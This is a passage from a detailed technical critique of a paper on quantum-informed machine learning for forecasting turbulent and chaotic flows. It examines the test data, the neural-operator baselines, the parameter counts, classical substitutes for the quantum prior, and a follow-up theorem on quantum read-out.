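Comparing 1,000 predicted snapshots with a shorter stretch of the true flow doesn't invalidate the statistical results, because the average velocity, the spectrum and the turbulent kinetic energy are all averages over time. The shorter stretch makes the true averages less certain, especially if it had only 60 snapshots. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between normal fluctuations and almost none.

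Comparing individual snapshots is more of a problem. The paper shows the true flow beside the predictions of QIML and several rival models at steps 10 to 100, which requires at least 91 consecutive snapshots, more than a test set of 60 contains. The team may have also used validation or training data, or had more than 595 snapshots. The three simulations may have produced 595 each, but even 1,785 snapshots would leave only about 180 for testing. The supplement also mentions "800 timesteps" without explaining what they cover.

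It is also unclear how much physical time 1,000 steps represent. The published text gives no Lyapunov time for this flow and no interval between snapshots. The supplement says that the team collected data over 100 turnover times, but does not define the term. If the 595 snapshots are evenly spaced over one such period, the possible meanings give very different intervals, shown here in wall time units of $\nu/u_\tau^2$:

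| Meaning of "turnover time" | Interval between snapshots | Length of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half-height divided by central velocity | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| Channel length divided by central velocity | 18 | 18,000 |
| Half-height divided by friction velocity | 30 | 30,000 |

In the reference simulation by Fukami and colleagues, the flow at a fixed point stayed correlated with its past for about 24 units near the wall and 16 at the centre. If snapshots were 18 or 30 units apart, each would contain little information about the next, so a one-step predictor would have almost nothing to learn. The first row is therefore the most plausible. If it is correct, the forecast lasted about 70 times the correlation time near the wall, which is long enough to distinguish a moving flow from a frozen one but not to rule out a slow drift that appears later.

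### Repeated runs and a classical network that kept moving

As with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the published evidence appears to come from one trained network of each type. Wang and colleagues don't report forecasts from several starting snapshots either. The three independent simulations add variety to the data but don't amount to three separate tests of the forecast.

The follow-up partly repeats the result, since a network without a prior collapsed there too, but it comes from the same group, uses the same type of predictor and takes its data from the first paper. The only channel-flow version the team reports training three times had additional constraints on groups of up to eight points. No one has yet counted how often the plain network freezes, or how often the original single-point prior prevents it.

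Not every classical network collapses. Fukami and colleagues trained theirs only to minimise the mean squared error, without any prior, and the turbulence sustained itself throughout a run of 10,000 steps, or 12,600 wall time units. The strength of the fluctuations agreed reasonably well with the reference simulation. However, the pattern changed too quickly, with a memory near the wall of 17 time units instead of 24, and the flow rate drifted from its correct value.

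They then used the network to supply the inlet flow for a real simulation. The fluctuations were slightly too weak at the inlet but recovered within about two half-heights downstream, and the flow stayed turbulent for 10,000 wall time units. The network produced each cross-section in about a 180th of the time that a driver simulation needed on the same processor. Wang and colleagues cite this work but did not compare their model with the network. They report results for the predicted cross-sections, not for a simulation fed by them, and a predictor of the streamwise velocity alone would not supply the other two velocity components that an inlet requires.

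The two studies are not directly comparable. The network of Fukami and colleagues received four quantities at each point instead of one, and it trained on about 7,000 pairs of snapshots, roughly 15 times as many as UCL's record seems to provide. Its success also depended on its design, because the fluctuations became too weak when the team compressed each snapshot into 192 numbers instead of 3,072. This was a milder form of the UCL baseline's failure. The prior may therefore be compensating for missing inputs, scarce data or an unsuitable network. It clearly benefits the plain Koopman model on this flow, but the abstract's claim that it "proves essential" holds only for that model and that training setup.

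## Comparison with neural operators

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues say that QIML's channel-flow forecasts "outperform leading partial differential equation solvers". They compared QIML with two neural networks from outside UCL, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and the Markov neural operator (MNO), rather than with the numerical programs that engineers normally use to solve flow equations. A neural operator learns to turn one whole field, such as a velocity field, into another. This comparison could show whether QIML's forecasts are good by the standards of other classical methods.

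### How the Fourier neural operator works

Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, designed a network that treats a field as a sum of waves and learns how to change each wave. It first converts the value at each grid point into a list of numbers, called channels. Each layer then updates these channels, written together as $v$:

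$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\Big(W v(x) + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v\big)(x)\Big)$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits $v$ into waves. The layer discards all waves above a chosen wave number and multiplies the rest by learned weights $R$. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ then turns the result back into a field. The matrix $W$ mixes the channels at each point separately, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the network converts the channels into the predicted field.

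The weights are complex numbers, so they can shift a wave as well as resize it. Multiplying a wave of wave number $k$ by $e^{-ikd}$ shifts it by a distance $d$. Doing this to every wave shifts the whole pattern in a single layer, however large $d$ is. A convolutional network may need many layers to do the same.

The filter cannot create new waves, but the nonlinear function can. Squaring a wave shows how:

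$$\sin^2(kx) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos(2kx)$$

The square of a wave with wave number $k$ contains a wave with wave number $2k$, so the network can recover detail that the filter removes. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, cutting the true flow off at 20 wave numbers caused an error of about 2%, but a network whose filter kept only 12 predicted the flow to within 1%.

This effect can also ruin a rollout. A grid with 64 points per side can represent wave numbers only up to 32. If the nonlinear function turns wave 20 into wave 40, the result has exactly the same values at the grid points as wave 24. The network then processes this error, called aliasing, as real detail and passes it on to the next step. *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators* (McCabe, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of aliasing when FNOs predicted Kolmogorov flow. Networks that kept every wave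 number were slightly more accurate at first than those with a lower cutoff, but they soon diverged, and the error grew from the finest scales. The networks with a lower cutoff lasted longer.

### How the Markov neural operator works

*Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems* (Li, Liu-Schiaffini et al., 2021) adapts the FNO to long forecasts of chaotic systems. Its Markov neural operator takes one snapshot and predicts the next, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. It uses ordinary FNO layers, and most of the changes are in the training.

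One change gives fine detail more weight in the loss. If $\hat f(n)$ is the error in the wave with wave number $n$, the loss is

$$\sum_n \left(1 + n^2 + \dots + n^{2k}\right)|\hat f(n)|^2$$

where $k$ is 0, 1 or 2. With $k=1$, an error at wave number 10 counts 101 times as much as an equal error in the field's average. An ordinary squared error, which is the case $k=0$, gives both the same weight.

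Another change teaches the network to pull extreme states back towards normal ones. Many chaotic systems are dissipative, meaning that they lose energy whenever they have too much of it. For the systems that Li and colleagues studied, the energy obeys

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\lVert u\rVert^2 \le \alpha - \beta\lVert u\rVert^2$$

for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $\lVert u\rVert^2$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$, the right side is negative and the energy must fall. Simulated training data contain almost no such states, so a network has no reason to learn this behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore drew random states from a shell well outside the normal range and trained the network to turn each state $u$ into $\lambda u$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. On the Lorenz-63 system, this left the error over one step almost unchanged, at 0.056% compared with 0.057% without it.

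They also added a safeguard that takes over if a forecast goes far outside the normal range:

$$\hat u_{t+1} = \rho\,G(\hat u_t) + (1-\rho)\,\lambda\hat u_t$$

Here $G$ is the trained network, and $\rho$ falls smoothly from about 1 for ordinary states to about 0 for extreme ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fallback alone would bring a state ten times too large back to normal size in four steps. With UCL's value of 0.8, it would take 11.

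These measures mainly prevent forecasts from blowing up. For Kolmogorov flow at a Reynolds number of 500, a network without the dissipative training blew up when it started slightly outside the normal range, while the MNO returned to that range. Li and colleagues also ran the MNO for 10,000 steps without it blowing up. But the measures don't prevent the kind of freezing that ruined the plain Koopman model's channel-flow forecast, because a flow that loses its turbulence still satisfies the energy condition.

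### UCL's versions

Both of UCL's neural operators have 128 channels and four Fourier layers. Wang and colleagues report a filter of 32 × 32 frequencies for the FNO and describe the MNO's settings as similar.

| | Original FNO | Original MNO | UCL's operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Highest wave number in each direction | 12 | 20 | Probably 16 |
| Fourier layers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
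| Snapshots in each input | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Training data | 1,000 or 10,000 simulated flows | 72,000 snapshots | About 476 snapshots |

The original figures are for two-dimensional flows on the same 64 by 64 grid that UCL used. The figure of 476 is based on the assumption that UCL's full record had 595 snapshots.

The cutoff of 16 follows from the size of the network. If "32" counts positive and negative wave numbers together, the filter covers 32 values in one direction. It needs only 17 in the other, because the remaining waves of a real-valued field carry no new information. Four layers that connect 128 channels to 128 channels then have

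$$4 \times 128 \times 128 \times 32 \times 17 = 35{,}651{,}584$$

weights, or 99% of the 35,971,333 parameters that Wang and colleagues report. The cutoff is therefore within the usual range and well below the grid's limit of 32. This reduces the risk of aliasing but does not remove it, because $W$ still passes on the finer waves.

UCL's MNO may differ from the original in more important ways. The supplement describes the shell of extreme states and the fallback, but not the loss that gives fine detail more weight. If the team left out that loss, it tested the MNO without the feature most likely to preserve small eddies. The supplement also uses "Markov" for the layers inside the network, whereas Li and colleagues use it for the steps of the forecast.

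### The channel-flow test

The UCL team trained all the models on the same data and tested them in the same kind of rollout, where each step takes in one snapshot and outputs one. Wang and colleagues report that both neural operators drifted further from the true flow over time and failed to reproduce its long-term behaviour, while QIML best preserved the flow's structure.

The published evidence for this is a set of images of the velocity field between steps 10 and 100, which Wang and colleagues label "qualitative". They give no forecast error, energy spectrum, velocity distribution or turbulent kinetic energy for either operator. In the caption, they describe two types of failure among the classical models, an overly smooth flow and unphysical artefacts, but do not say which operators showed them, so readers cannot tell from the text whether the MNO's safeguards worked.

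A forecast can also diverge from the true flow without failing. At the most plausible interval between snapshots, 100 steps cover at least seven times the period over which the real flow at a fixed point stays correlated with its past, so QIML should have diverged by then too. It is more useful to check whether each forecast still looks and moves like turbulence, though images allow only a rough check.

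The images also stop at step 100, although Wang and colleagues tested QIML's stability over 1,000 steps. They report no later results for the operators, so the paper does not compare how long the three methods remain stable.

### Why the operators may have failed

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that operators usually train on true snapshots or predict several steps at once, so small errors build up when the operators use their own predictions as input. This is a real problem, but it applies equally to QIML, whose network also trains on pairs of true snapshots. It is a poor explanation for the MNO in particular, because Li and colleagues trained their MNO on single steps and then ran it for 10,000 steps.

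The other explanation is that a cross-section of a channel has no governing equation of its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both operators have shown "strong performance in equation-driven PDE systems", including Kolmogorov flow, whose governing equations are known.

However, neither operator uses those equations. Li and colleagues noted in 2020 that a neural operator needs only data. Its suitability depends on whether the current snapshot contains enough information to determine the next one. A complete snapshot is enough for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow, but a channel cross-section is not. This undermines the theory behind the MNO for the cross-section, because the theory assumes that a fixed rule turns each state into the next. The energy condition may fail too, since turbulence can carry extra energy into the cross-section.

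QIML lacks the same information, so the missing information explains why the task is hard but not why the operators did worse. The original FNO received ten past snapshots, which can reveal how the flow is changing and so replace some of the missing information. Giving every model ten snapshots would show how much of the failure came from the restriction to one.

The concession about known equations also limits the claim that QIML "outperforms all baseline models". Wang and colleagues say they trained the operators on the same datasets as QIML, but they publish operator results only for channel flow, not for the two systems on which they expect operators to do well.

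Kolmogorov flow would be an especially useful test, because the prior reduced the typical error there by only about 3%. The choice of network can make a much larger difference. In a less turbulent Kolmogorov flow (Reynolds number 40), Li and colleagues measured an error of 1.9% for the MNO and 5.5% for a U-Net, a common type of convolutional network. They trained both with an ordinary squared-error loss. So an operator might beat QIML on this system by more than the prior improved the Koopman model.

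### Parameter counts

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say that QIML needs "orders-of-magnitude fewer trainable parameters" than the other models. Their own totals show a difference of about one order of magnitude:

| Model | Trainable parameters | Size relative to QIML |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Koopman model | 4,534,872 | 1.0 |
| QIML, including the prior | Under 4,535,172 | 1 |
| UCL's FNO | 35,971,333 | 7.9 |
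| UCL's MNO | 45,823,681 | 10.1 |
| Original two-dimensional FNO | 414,517 | 0.09 |

QIML's Koopman network has 4.5 million parameters, and the quantum prior adds fewer than 300, or less than 0.01%. The supplement's table of model sizes can mislead because it lists the prior's "<300" parameters in the same column as the FNO's 36 million. The ratio between those two figures, about 120,000, leaves out the Koopman network.

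The published totals may understate QIML's advantage in one respect. Each of the FNO's filter weights is a complex number, made up of two real numbers, and the calculation for the filter matches the published total only if each weight counts once. Counting the real numbers separately would make the FNO about 16 times the size of QIML.

The operators' size was largely UCL's choice. The original FNO worked on a 64 by 64 grid with about an eleventh as many parameters as QIML, and UCL's version has 87 times as many as that original. A smaller FNO might have done better or worse on channel flow, so the comparison cannot show that operators need to be larger than QIML.

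The extra size may even have harmed the operators. The 476 training snapshots provide 475 pairs, each with 4,096 values to predict, or about 1.9 million in total. UCL's FNO has 18 parameters for each of these values, and QIML has 2.3. A network with so many parameters can memorise its training data instead of learning how the flow behaves. More data can help, as in Li and colleagues' 2020 tests, where ten times as many training flows reduced the FNO's error on one fluid problem from 15.6% to 8.3%.

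QIML's small size does not explain its stability either. The plain Koopman model is just as small, and it froze.

### Other classical methods for stable rollouts

When *Science Advances* published the UCL paper, the FNO was more than five years old and the MNO nearly five. They do not represent the best that classical methods can do, but both are reasonable reference points because many newer methods build on them. *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026), for example, calls the FNO the "ancestor" of part of its network, SpectraNet.

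Wang and colleagues cite McCabe and colleagues as evidence that operators accumulate errors, but McCabe and colleagues also propose remedies, such as limiting how strongly the Fourier filter can amplify its input. With this and other changes, they extended the time before a global weather forecast became unstable by up to 800%, without increasing the amount of computation. In a simpler model of shallow water on a rotating sphere, their networks showed no instability. UCL's description of its FNO includes none of these changes.

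Other methods change what the network predicts or how it trains. SpectraNet predicts the change from one snapshot to the next rather than the whole next snapshot, and trains over several steps so that its training inputs include its own errors. However, according to *Inertial Manifold Neural Operator for Dissipative Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations* (2026), FNOs that train reliably over short sequences can become unstable in training when the sequences get longer. The method in that paper builds into the network the system's tendency to lose energy.

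PDE-Refiner, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2023, makes an initial prediction and then corrects it in several passes so that it also captures weak, fine-scale waves. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) adds a generative final layer to an existing operator. In tests similar to UCL's, networks trained on single steps made 100-step forecasts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow. The extra layer made the forecasts more stable, although a type of generative model that needs more computation may still be better for very complex flows.

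Some methods guarantee that a forecast cannot grow without limit. *ECO* (2025) does this through the design of the operator itself. A method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) strictly requires the model to lose energy outside a learned boundary, as Chandler (2026) explains in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*. Inside the boundary, the model can still behave chaotically. These guarantees are stronger than the MNO's training on extreme states, but they would not necessarily solve UCL's channel-flow problem, because a frozen forecast also stays within bounds.

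The classical method closest to QIML is the Poincaré Flow Neural Network from *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way* (2025). Like QIML, it uses a Koopman network. It aims to reproduce both the short-term motion and the long-run statistics of dissipative chaos without being given the invariant measure separately. Xiao Xue, a lead author of the UCL paper, is also an author of this work. Wang and colleagues cite it to support their use of a nearly unitary matrix but do not compare QIML with it.

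They tested none of the methods in this table:

| Method | Date | Relation to the UCL paper |
|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues' stabilised operators | June 2023 | Cited |
| PDE-Refiner | 2023 | Cited |
| Poincaré Flow Neural Network | March 2025 | Cited |
| Energy-constrained operator (ECO) | December 2025 | Appeared between the first preprint and publication |
| Diffusion last layer | February 2026 | Appeared between the first preprint and publication |
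| SpectraNet | May 2026 | Appeared after publication |
| Inertial manifold operator | August 2026 | Appeared after publication |
| MIT's bounded models | November 2026 | Announced after publication |

The team could not reasonably have tested the last three, and would have had little time to add the two before them. The three cited methods and the classical inflow network by Fukami and colleagues are more serious omissions. The comparison also omits methods that train a network to match a classically estimated invariant measure.

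QIML also differs from the operators in both its network and its use of a prior, so the existing test can't separate the effects of the two. The prior acts only on the predicted snapshot, so the team could add the same loss terms to an FNO. Wang and colleagues leave open whether other classical models could use the prior as effectively. If an FNO with the prior also kept the channel flow turbulent, the benefit would not depend on the Koopman network.

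## Whether the prior has to be quantum

The forecasting network receives the prior as a fixed list of probabilities. It would train the same way whether the list came from a quantum chip, an emulator, a conventional neural network or a simple count of the training data. A quantum circuit can therefore help only if it produces a better list than classical methods do, or uses fewer resources to produce it.

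### The autoencoder comparison

Wang and colleagues tested one classical alternative, for turbulent channel flow. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same data and used it to produce a classical prior (C-Prior) with as many entries as the Q-Prior. The forecasting network had the same design in both cases.

A variational autoencoder has two parts. An encoder compresses each sample $x$ into a few numbers $z$, with some random noise, and a decoder turns those numbers into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In its simplest form, training minimises

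$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second keeps the distribution of compressed numbers, $q(z|x)$, close to a standard bell curve, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers drawn from that curve into new samples, and the frequencies of those samples give a prior.

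| Source of the prior | Parameters in the prior | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuit on Garnet | Under 300 | Structures keep changing over time |
| Large autoencoder | More than 120,000 | Good large-scale statistics, but nearly static after step 20 and too little fine-scale energy |
| Small autoencoder | About 300 | Overly smooth, without meaningful small-scale statistics |

Since the network design and the data stay the same, this comparison tests the effect of the prior's source more directly than the one with neural operators. It shows that a learned target doesn't automatically keep a forecast moving. But it covers only one type of classical model, apparently with one training run at each size, so it can't show that classical priors are worse in general.

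The failure of the small autoencoder is weak evidence for a quantum benefit. A histogram with 256 bins, as in the Garnet prior, has 255 free values because the shares must add up to 1, so it fits within the same budget of 300 parameters. It can represent any distribution over those bins exactly. Even a bell curve, with two parameters, can match the average and spread. The autoencoder probably collapsed because of a known weakness of variational autoencoders, whose decoders can learn to ignore the random input and produce nearly the same output every time.

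Wang and colleagues also estimate that a conventional network needs about 250,000 parameters to approximate any distribution over 1,024 points, although a plain list of probabilities needs only 1,023. The 10-qubit emulated circuits use 120 to 180 angles, six to nine times fewer parameters than the list, but circuits this small can represent only some of the distributions that the list can.

It is harder to explain why the forecast with the large autoencoder froze. Both priors are probably velocity histograms, which contain no information about how the flow changes over time or how its fine structures fit together. The autoencoder may have learned a less accurate histogram, the loss weights may have suited the quantum prior better, or the two forecasting networks may have differed by chance.

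### The missing control

The most direct test would keep the network and the loss but replace the quantum prior with a plain histogram of the training data. Wang and colleagues do not report this control. It matters because the circuit learns from samples of the same data and so approximates that histogram.

Let $h(x)$ be the share of training data in bin $x$, $p_\theta(x)$ the circuit's probability for that bin, and $\hat{q}(x)$ the network's prediction. Switching from the histogram to the circuit changes the Kullback–Leibler penalty by

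$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{q}\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{q}\,\|\,h) = \sum_x \hat{q}(x)\,\ln\frac{h(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

If the circuit learns the histogram perfectly, the logarithm is zero in every bin and the two Kullback–Leibler penalties are identical. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalties are then identical too, because they also depend only on the list. The circuit can therefore improve on the histogram only if its errors in reproducing the histogram happen to help. If every circuit probability is within 5% of the histogram's, the Kullback–Leibler penalties differ by at most about 0.05.

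Some of the circuit's errors in reproducing the histogram could be useful. A histogram of limited data is jagged, and an empty bin makes the penalty infinite for any prediction that puts probability there. A circuit with few angles can't reproduce every random bump, so it may smooth the histogram. Ordinary methods can do this too, for example by merging bins or replacing each data point with a narrow bell curve. A fair test would compare the quantum prior with both a raw histogram and a smoothed one.

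| Comparison | What it tests | Reported in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum prior against no prior | Whether a statistical target helps | For all three systems |
| Quantum prior against autoencoder | Whether the circuit beats one classical generator | For channel flow |
| Quantum prior against plain or smoothed histogram | Whether the circuit adds anything to the statistics of its training data | No |

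The control would be easy to run, since the team's training scripts read the prior from a file and only that file would need to change.

### Classical methods that use the data directly

DySLIM, which Yair Schiff and colleagues presented in 2024, already trains forecasting networks on statistics estimated from samples. It compares a batch of true states with a batch of predicted states and adds the discrepancy to the usual prediction loss. In simplified form,

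$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(u_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(\hat{u}_j)\right\rVert_{\mathcal{H}}^2$$

where the $u_i$ are true states, the $\hat{u}_j$ are predicted ones and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same MMD that QIML uses, but the target comes straight from the data, without a generator in between.

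DySLIM also compares whole states, such as all 512 values of a Kuramoto–Sivashinsky snapshot, so it can penalise a wrong spatial arrangement, which a histogram of single velocities cannot detect. Schiff and colleagues reported that it gave better short-term tracking and long-run statistics than other training objectives on systems including the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow.

Wang and colleagues mention DySLIM but do not compare QIML with it. They object that estimating an invariant measure from trajectories can be slow and inaccurate, especially for systems with many dimensions. But their own circuit also learns from trajectory samples, so it inherits any sampling error and adds a fitting error, plus measurement noise if it runs on a chip. A histogram of single velocities avoids the difficulty of estimating a distribution over whole flow states, with or without a quantum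 circuit.

### A later test by another group

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company TuringQ, added different quantum priors to UCL's network design and trained it on UCL's data. For Kolmogorov flow, their prior describes how the strength of the fluid's rotation is divided among waves of different lengths and directions. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it describes the joint distribution of slope and curvature. They also tested a separate network on Lorenz-63, the three-variable convection model. In each case, they applied the penalty to short rollouts.

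| System | Error without prior | Error with prior | Reduction | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov flow | 196.34 | 66.74 | 66.0% | 318 |
| Lorenz-63 | 74.50 | 50.02 | 32.9% | 500 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 3.413 | 3.364 | 1.42% | 500 |

The errors are mean squared errors. UCL's own gains were in the opposite order, larger on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (17.25%) than on Kolmogorov flow (6.57%). The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in forecast length, training time and choice of statistic, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup.

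Much of the large Kolmogorov gain comes from predicting a simple statistic, the average flow, more accurately. The mean squared error is the squared error of the average flow plus the variance of the remaining differences. Zhou and colleagues report that the error of the average flow fell from 96.68 to 0.62, which accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction of 129.6. An ordinary computer can calculate the true average flow by averaging snapshots, so a penalty for departing from that average would be another useful control.

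All the priors in these forecasts came from simulated circuits. Zhou and colleagues calculated that one version of their main circuit would need 28,462 two-qubit gates on an IBM chip and would have about a $5\times10^{-46}$ chance of finishing without a gate error. They also built a prior from measurements on photonic hardware, but did not use it in the forecasts.

The researchers compared quantum and classical models as sources of the prior, using Lorenz-63. Each model learned distributions over 256 bins at five settings of the system, then predicted the distributions at 96 other settings. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they match perfectly and 0.69 when they don't overlap.

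| Model | Trainable weights | Average divergence at new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based circuit | 2,976 | 0.00053 |
| Adapted UCL circuit | 2,976 | 0.00056 |
| Classical neural network | 2,963 | 0.00124 |
| Quantum walk | 2,976 | 0.00132 |

Both circuits were more than twice as accurate as the classical network, which is some evidence that quantum circuits can be a good choice of model. But the quantum walk did slightly worse than the classical network, so a quantum design alone is not enough to improve accuracy. The three quantum models also started from a distribution calculated from the training data, a head start not mentioned in the description of the classical network.

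The test leaves out an even simpler classical method, which is to store the distributions in tables and interpolate between them to estimate the distributions at other settings. Five tables of 256 bins contain 1,275 free values, fewer than half the number of weights in any of the models. All four models were also accurate to within 0.002. Zhou and colleagues compare forecasts with a quantum prior only against forecasts without any prior, so they do not test whether differences this small affect a forecast.

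Their results also raise doubts about how well a very small circuit can represent more complicated statistics. When they trained a UCL circuit with 192 weights for a single Lorenz-63 setting, its divergence was 0.071, over a hundred times that of the larger graph-based circuit. The cause could be the smaller circuit's size, starting state or training settings. A plain table would have needed 255 values, only 63 more than the circuit.

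### Why an ordinary computer can run these circuits

An emulator stores the state of $n$ qubits as a list of $2^n$ complex numbers, the amplitudes. To rotate one qubit, it pairs each amplitude in which that qubit is 0 with the one in which it is 1 and all the others are the same. It then replaces each pair:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_0' \\ a_1' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} r_{00} & r_{01} \\ r_{10} & r_{11} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a_0 \\ a_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

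The four numbers $r$ depend on the rotation angle. A controlled-Z gate only changes the sign of amplitudes in which both of its qubits are 1. After the last gate, squaring the size of each amplitude gives the exact probability of the corresponding readout, without the random error of a limited number of shots.

The UCL circuit for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has 120 rotations and 1,024 amplitudes, so one run takes about 123,000 amplitude updates for the rotations. A 15-qubit circuit with 270 rotations takes about 8.8 million. A laptop can do either in well under a second. The cost doubles with every added qubit, as the memory for the amplitudes shows (at 16 bytes each):

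| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 petabytes |

At 10 to 15 qubits, a classical emulator reproduces every effect of entanglement exactly and with negligible computation. Wang and colleagues write that classical simulations cannot natively use entanglement to represent complex correlations efficiently, which is a fair concern for large circuits in general.

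All of the published percentage gains came from emulated priors, so the accuracy results are evidence that a statistical target can improve this network, but not that the task needs a quantum computer.

### The case for a quantum advantage

Wang and colleagues argue that distant points in chaotic flows are statistically linked, and that classical generators struggle to capture these links because they often build a distribution from independent or local parts. Entangled qubits can compactly represent some distributions with such links. The team hypothesizes that the structure of chaotic data may be "functionally analogous" to entanglement.

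The argument does not fit the April experiments well, because a histogram of single velocities contains no links between places for entanglement to store. Some classical models also represent links between distant places without storing a full table, so showing that independent parts are inadequate does not show that a quantum circuit is necessary.

The case also rests partly on storage, since an $n$-qubit state has $2^n$ amplitudes. But Holevo's bound limits the information a measurement can extract to $n$ ordinary bits, so a single shot of a 10-qubit circuit yields at most 10 bits. Wang and colleagues reply that the forecasting network needs only a summary of the flow's long-run behaviour, so it does not have to recover the full dataset from the qubits.

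This reply is reasonable, but the summary in the April paper is the circuit's entire output distribution. The Kullback–Leibler term needs a probability for every bin. Repeated shots can estimate these probabilities when there are only 1,024 bins, but at 50 qubits, the size the team proposes for the near term, even an average of one shot per bin would take about $10^{15}$ shots. A larger circuit would have to supply selected statistics instead of the full distribution.

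The circuit also stores less about the flow than its number of amplitudes suggests. Its starting state and gates are fixed, so the 120 angles determine all 1,024 amplitudes. The prior can therefore be reproduced from the angles and contains no more information about the flow than they do.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious in places than their title's "practical quantum advantage" suggests. They do not claim an "unassailable advantage", they note that better classical algorithms have overturned many earlier claims, and they accept that large classical generators might give comparable forecasts. But they maintain these methods are unlikely to reproduce the compression and efficient read-out that they see as the source of the advantage. The April experiments don't establish this, because the circuits are small enough to calculate exactly.

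### The theorem in the follow-up

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a more formal argument in *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos*, the UCL team's June 2026 follow-up, which has also appeared under another title. They generalise the prior to $k$ sites at once. Each site gets $q$ qubits and therefore $2^q$ bins, so the circuit has $n=kq$ qubits. They classify the April prior as the single-site case, $k=1$.

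Their result has two stages, representation and read-out. For representation, they compare three ways to store a joint distribution:

| Method | Number of parameters | With $k=2$, $q=5$ | With $k=8$, $q=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | $2^{kq}-1$ | 1,023 | About 1.1 trillion |
| Independent places | $k(2^q-1)$ | 62 | 248 |
| Quantum circuit | Polynomial in $kq$, if a suitable circuit exists | Depends on the circuit | Depends on the circuit |

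Treating the places as independent saves space but loses every correlation between them. A circuit can keep the correlations and still be much smaller than the table. The proof assumes that a circuit of modest size can produce the required distribution to a fixed accuracy, but it does not show that turbulence statistics meet this condition. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the best classical generator may be just as compact, so this stage does not show that quantum methods need less space than classical ones.

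The proved separation is in the read-out stage and concerns Pauli observables. A Pauli observable specifies an X, Y or Z measurement, or no measurement, for each qubit. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the observable's value is the average product of the results. Z is the ordinary readout of 0 or 1, while X and Y also reveal information about the phases of the amplitudes, which a histogram of ordinary readouts omits.

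In the task that the theorem covers, an experimenter must finish measuring before learning which observable to estimate. With one copy of the state at a time, this is hard, because measuring X on a qubit destroys the information about Z. Measuring two copies together avoids the conflict. If the experimenter pairs up corresponding qubits and measures each pair in what physicists call the Bell basis, the results give a value of +1 or −1 for every Pauli observable $P$ at once, with an average of

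$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{m}(P)] = \left[\mathrm{tr}(P\rho)\right]^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the circuit's state and $\mathrm{tr}(P\rho)$ is the true value of the observable. Taking a square root gives the size of that value but not its sign. To estimate it to within $\eta$ with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, a sufficient number of copy pairs is

$$M = \frac{2}{\eta^4}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $\eta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 3,745 pairs, regardless of the number of qubits. Wang and colleagues prove that any method that measures one copy at a time needs a number of copies that grows at least as fast as $2^n$. This separates two ways of measuring a quantum state. It does not separate quantum from classical computers, as the costs of the alternatives show:

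| What is available | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of copies of the state | Joint Bell measurements | Does not grow with $n$ |
| Single copies of the state | Any measurements, with ordinary memory between them | At least proportional to $2^n$ copies |
| The circuit's angles | Calculation on an ordinary computer | Time of order $2^n$, with no copies |
| The original flow data | Direct estimation of the statistic | Not covered by the theorem |

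UCL's team trained the circuit itself, so it has both the angles and the flow data. Wang and colleagues state that the theorem does not rule out a classical estimate from either.

The states that make the task hard are also unlike trained priors. The proof uses states $(I+s\alpha P)/2^n$ with $\alpha=0.9$, which are completely random except that one hidden observable, $P$, has an expectation value of 0.9 or −0.9, depending on the sign $s$. An ideal trained circuit produces a pure state, without this randomness, from a limited number of angles. The theorem therefore shows that no single-copy method can handle every state efficiently, but not that a particular turbulence prior is hard to read.

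The separation also disappears for ordinary histograms, the case that covers the April prior. Histograms depend only on Z measurements, which can all be made together, so one set of ordinary shots serves for all of them. By the standard bound, about 150 single copies are enough to estimate any one Z observable to within 0.2 with 90% confidence, far fewer than the 3,745 pairs in the Bell method.

### What the follow-up tested

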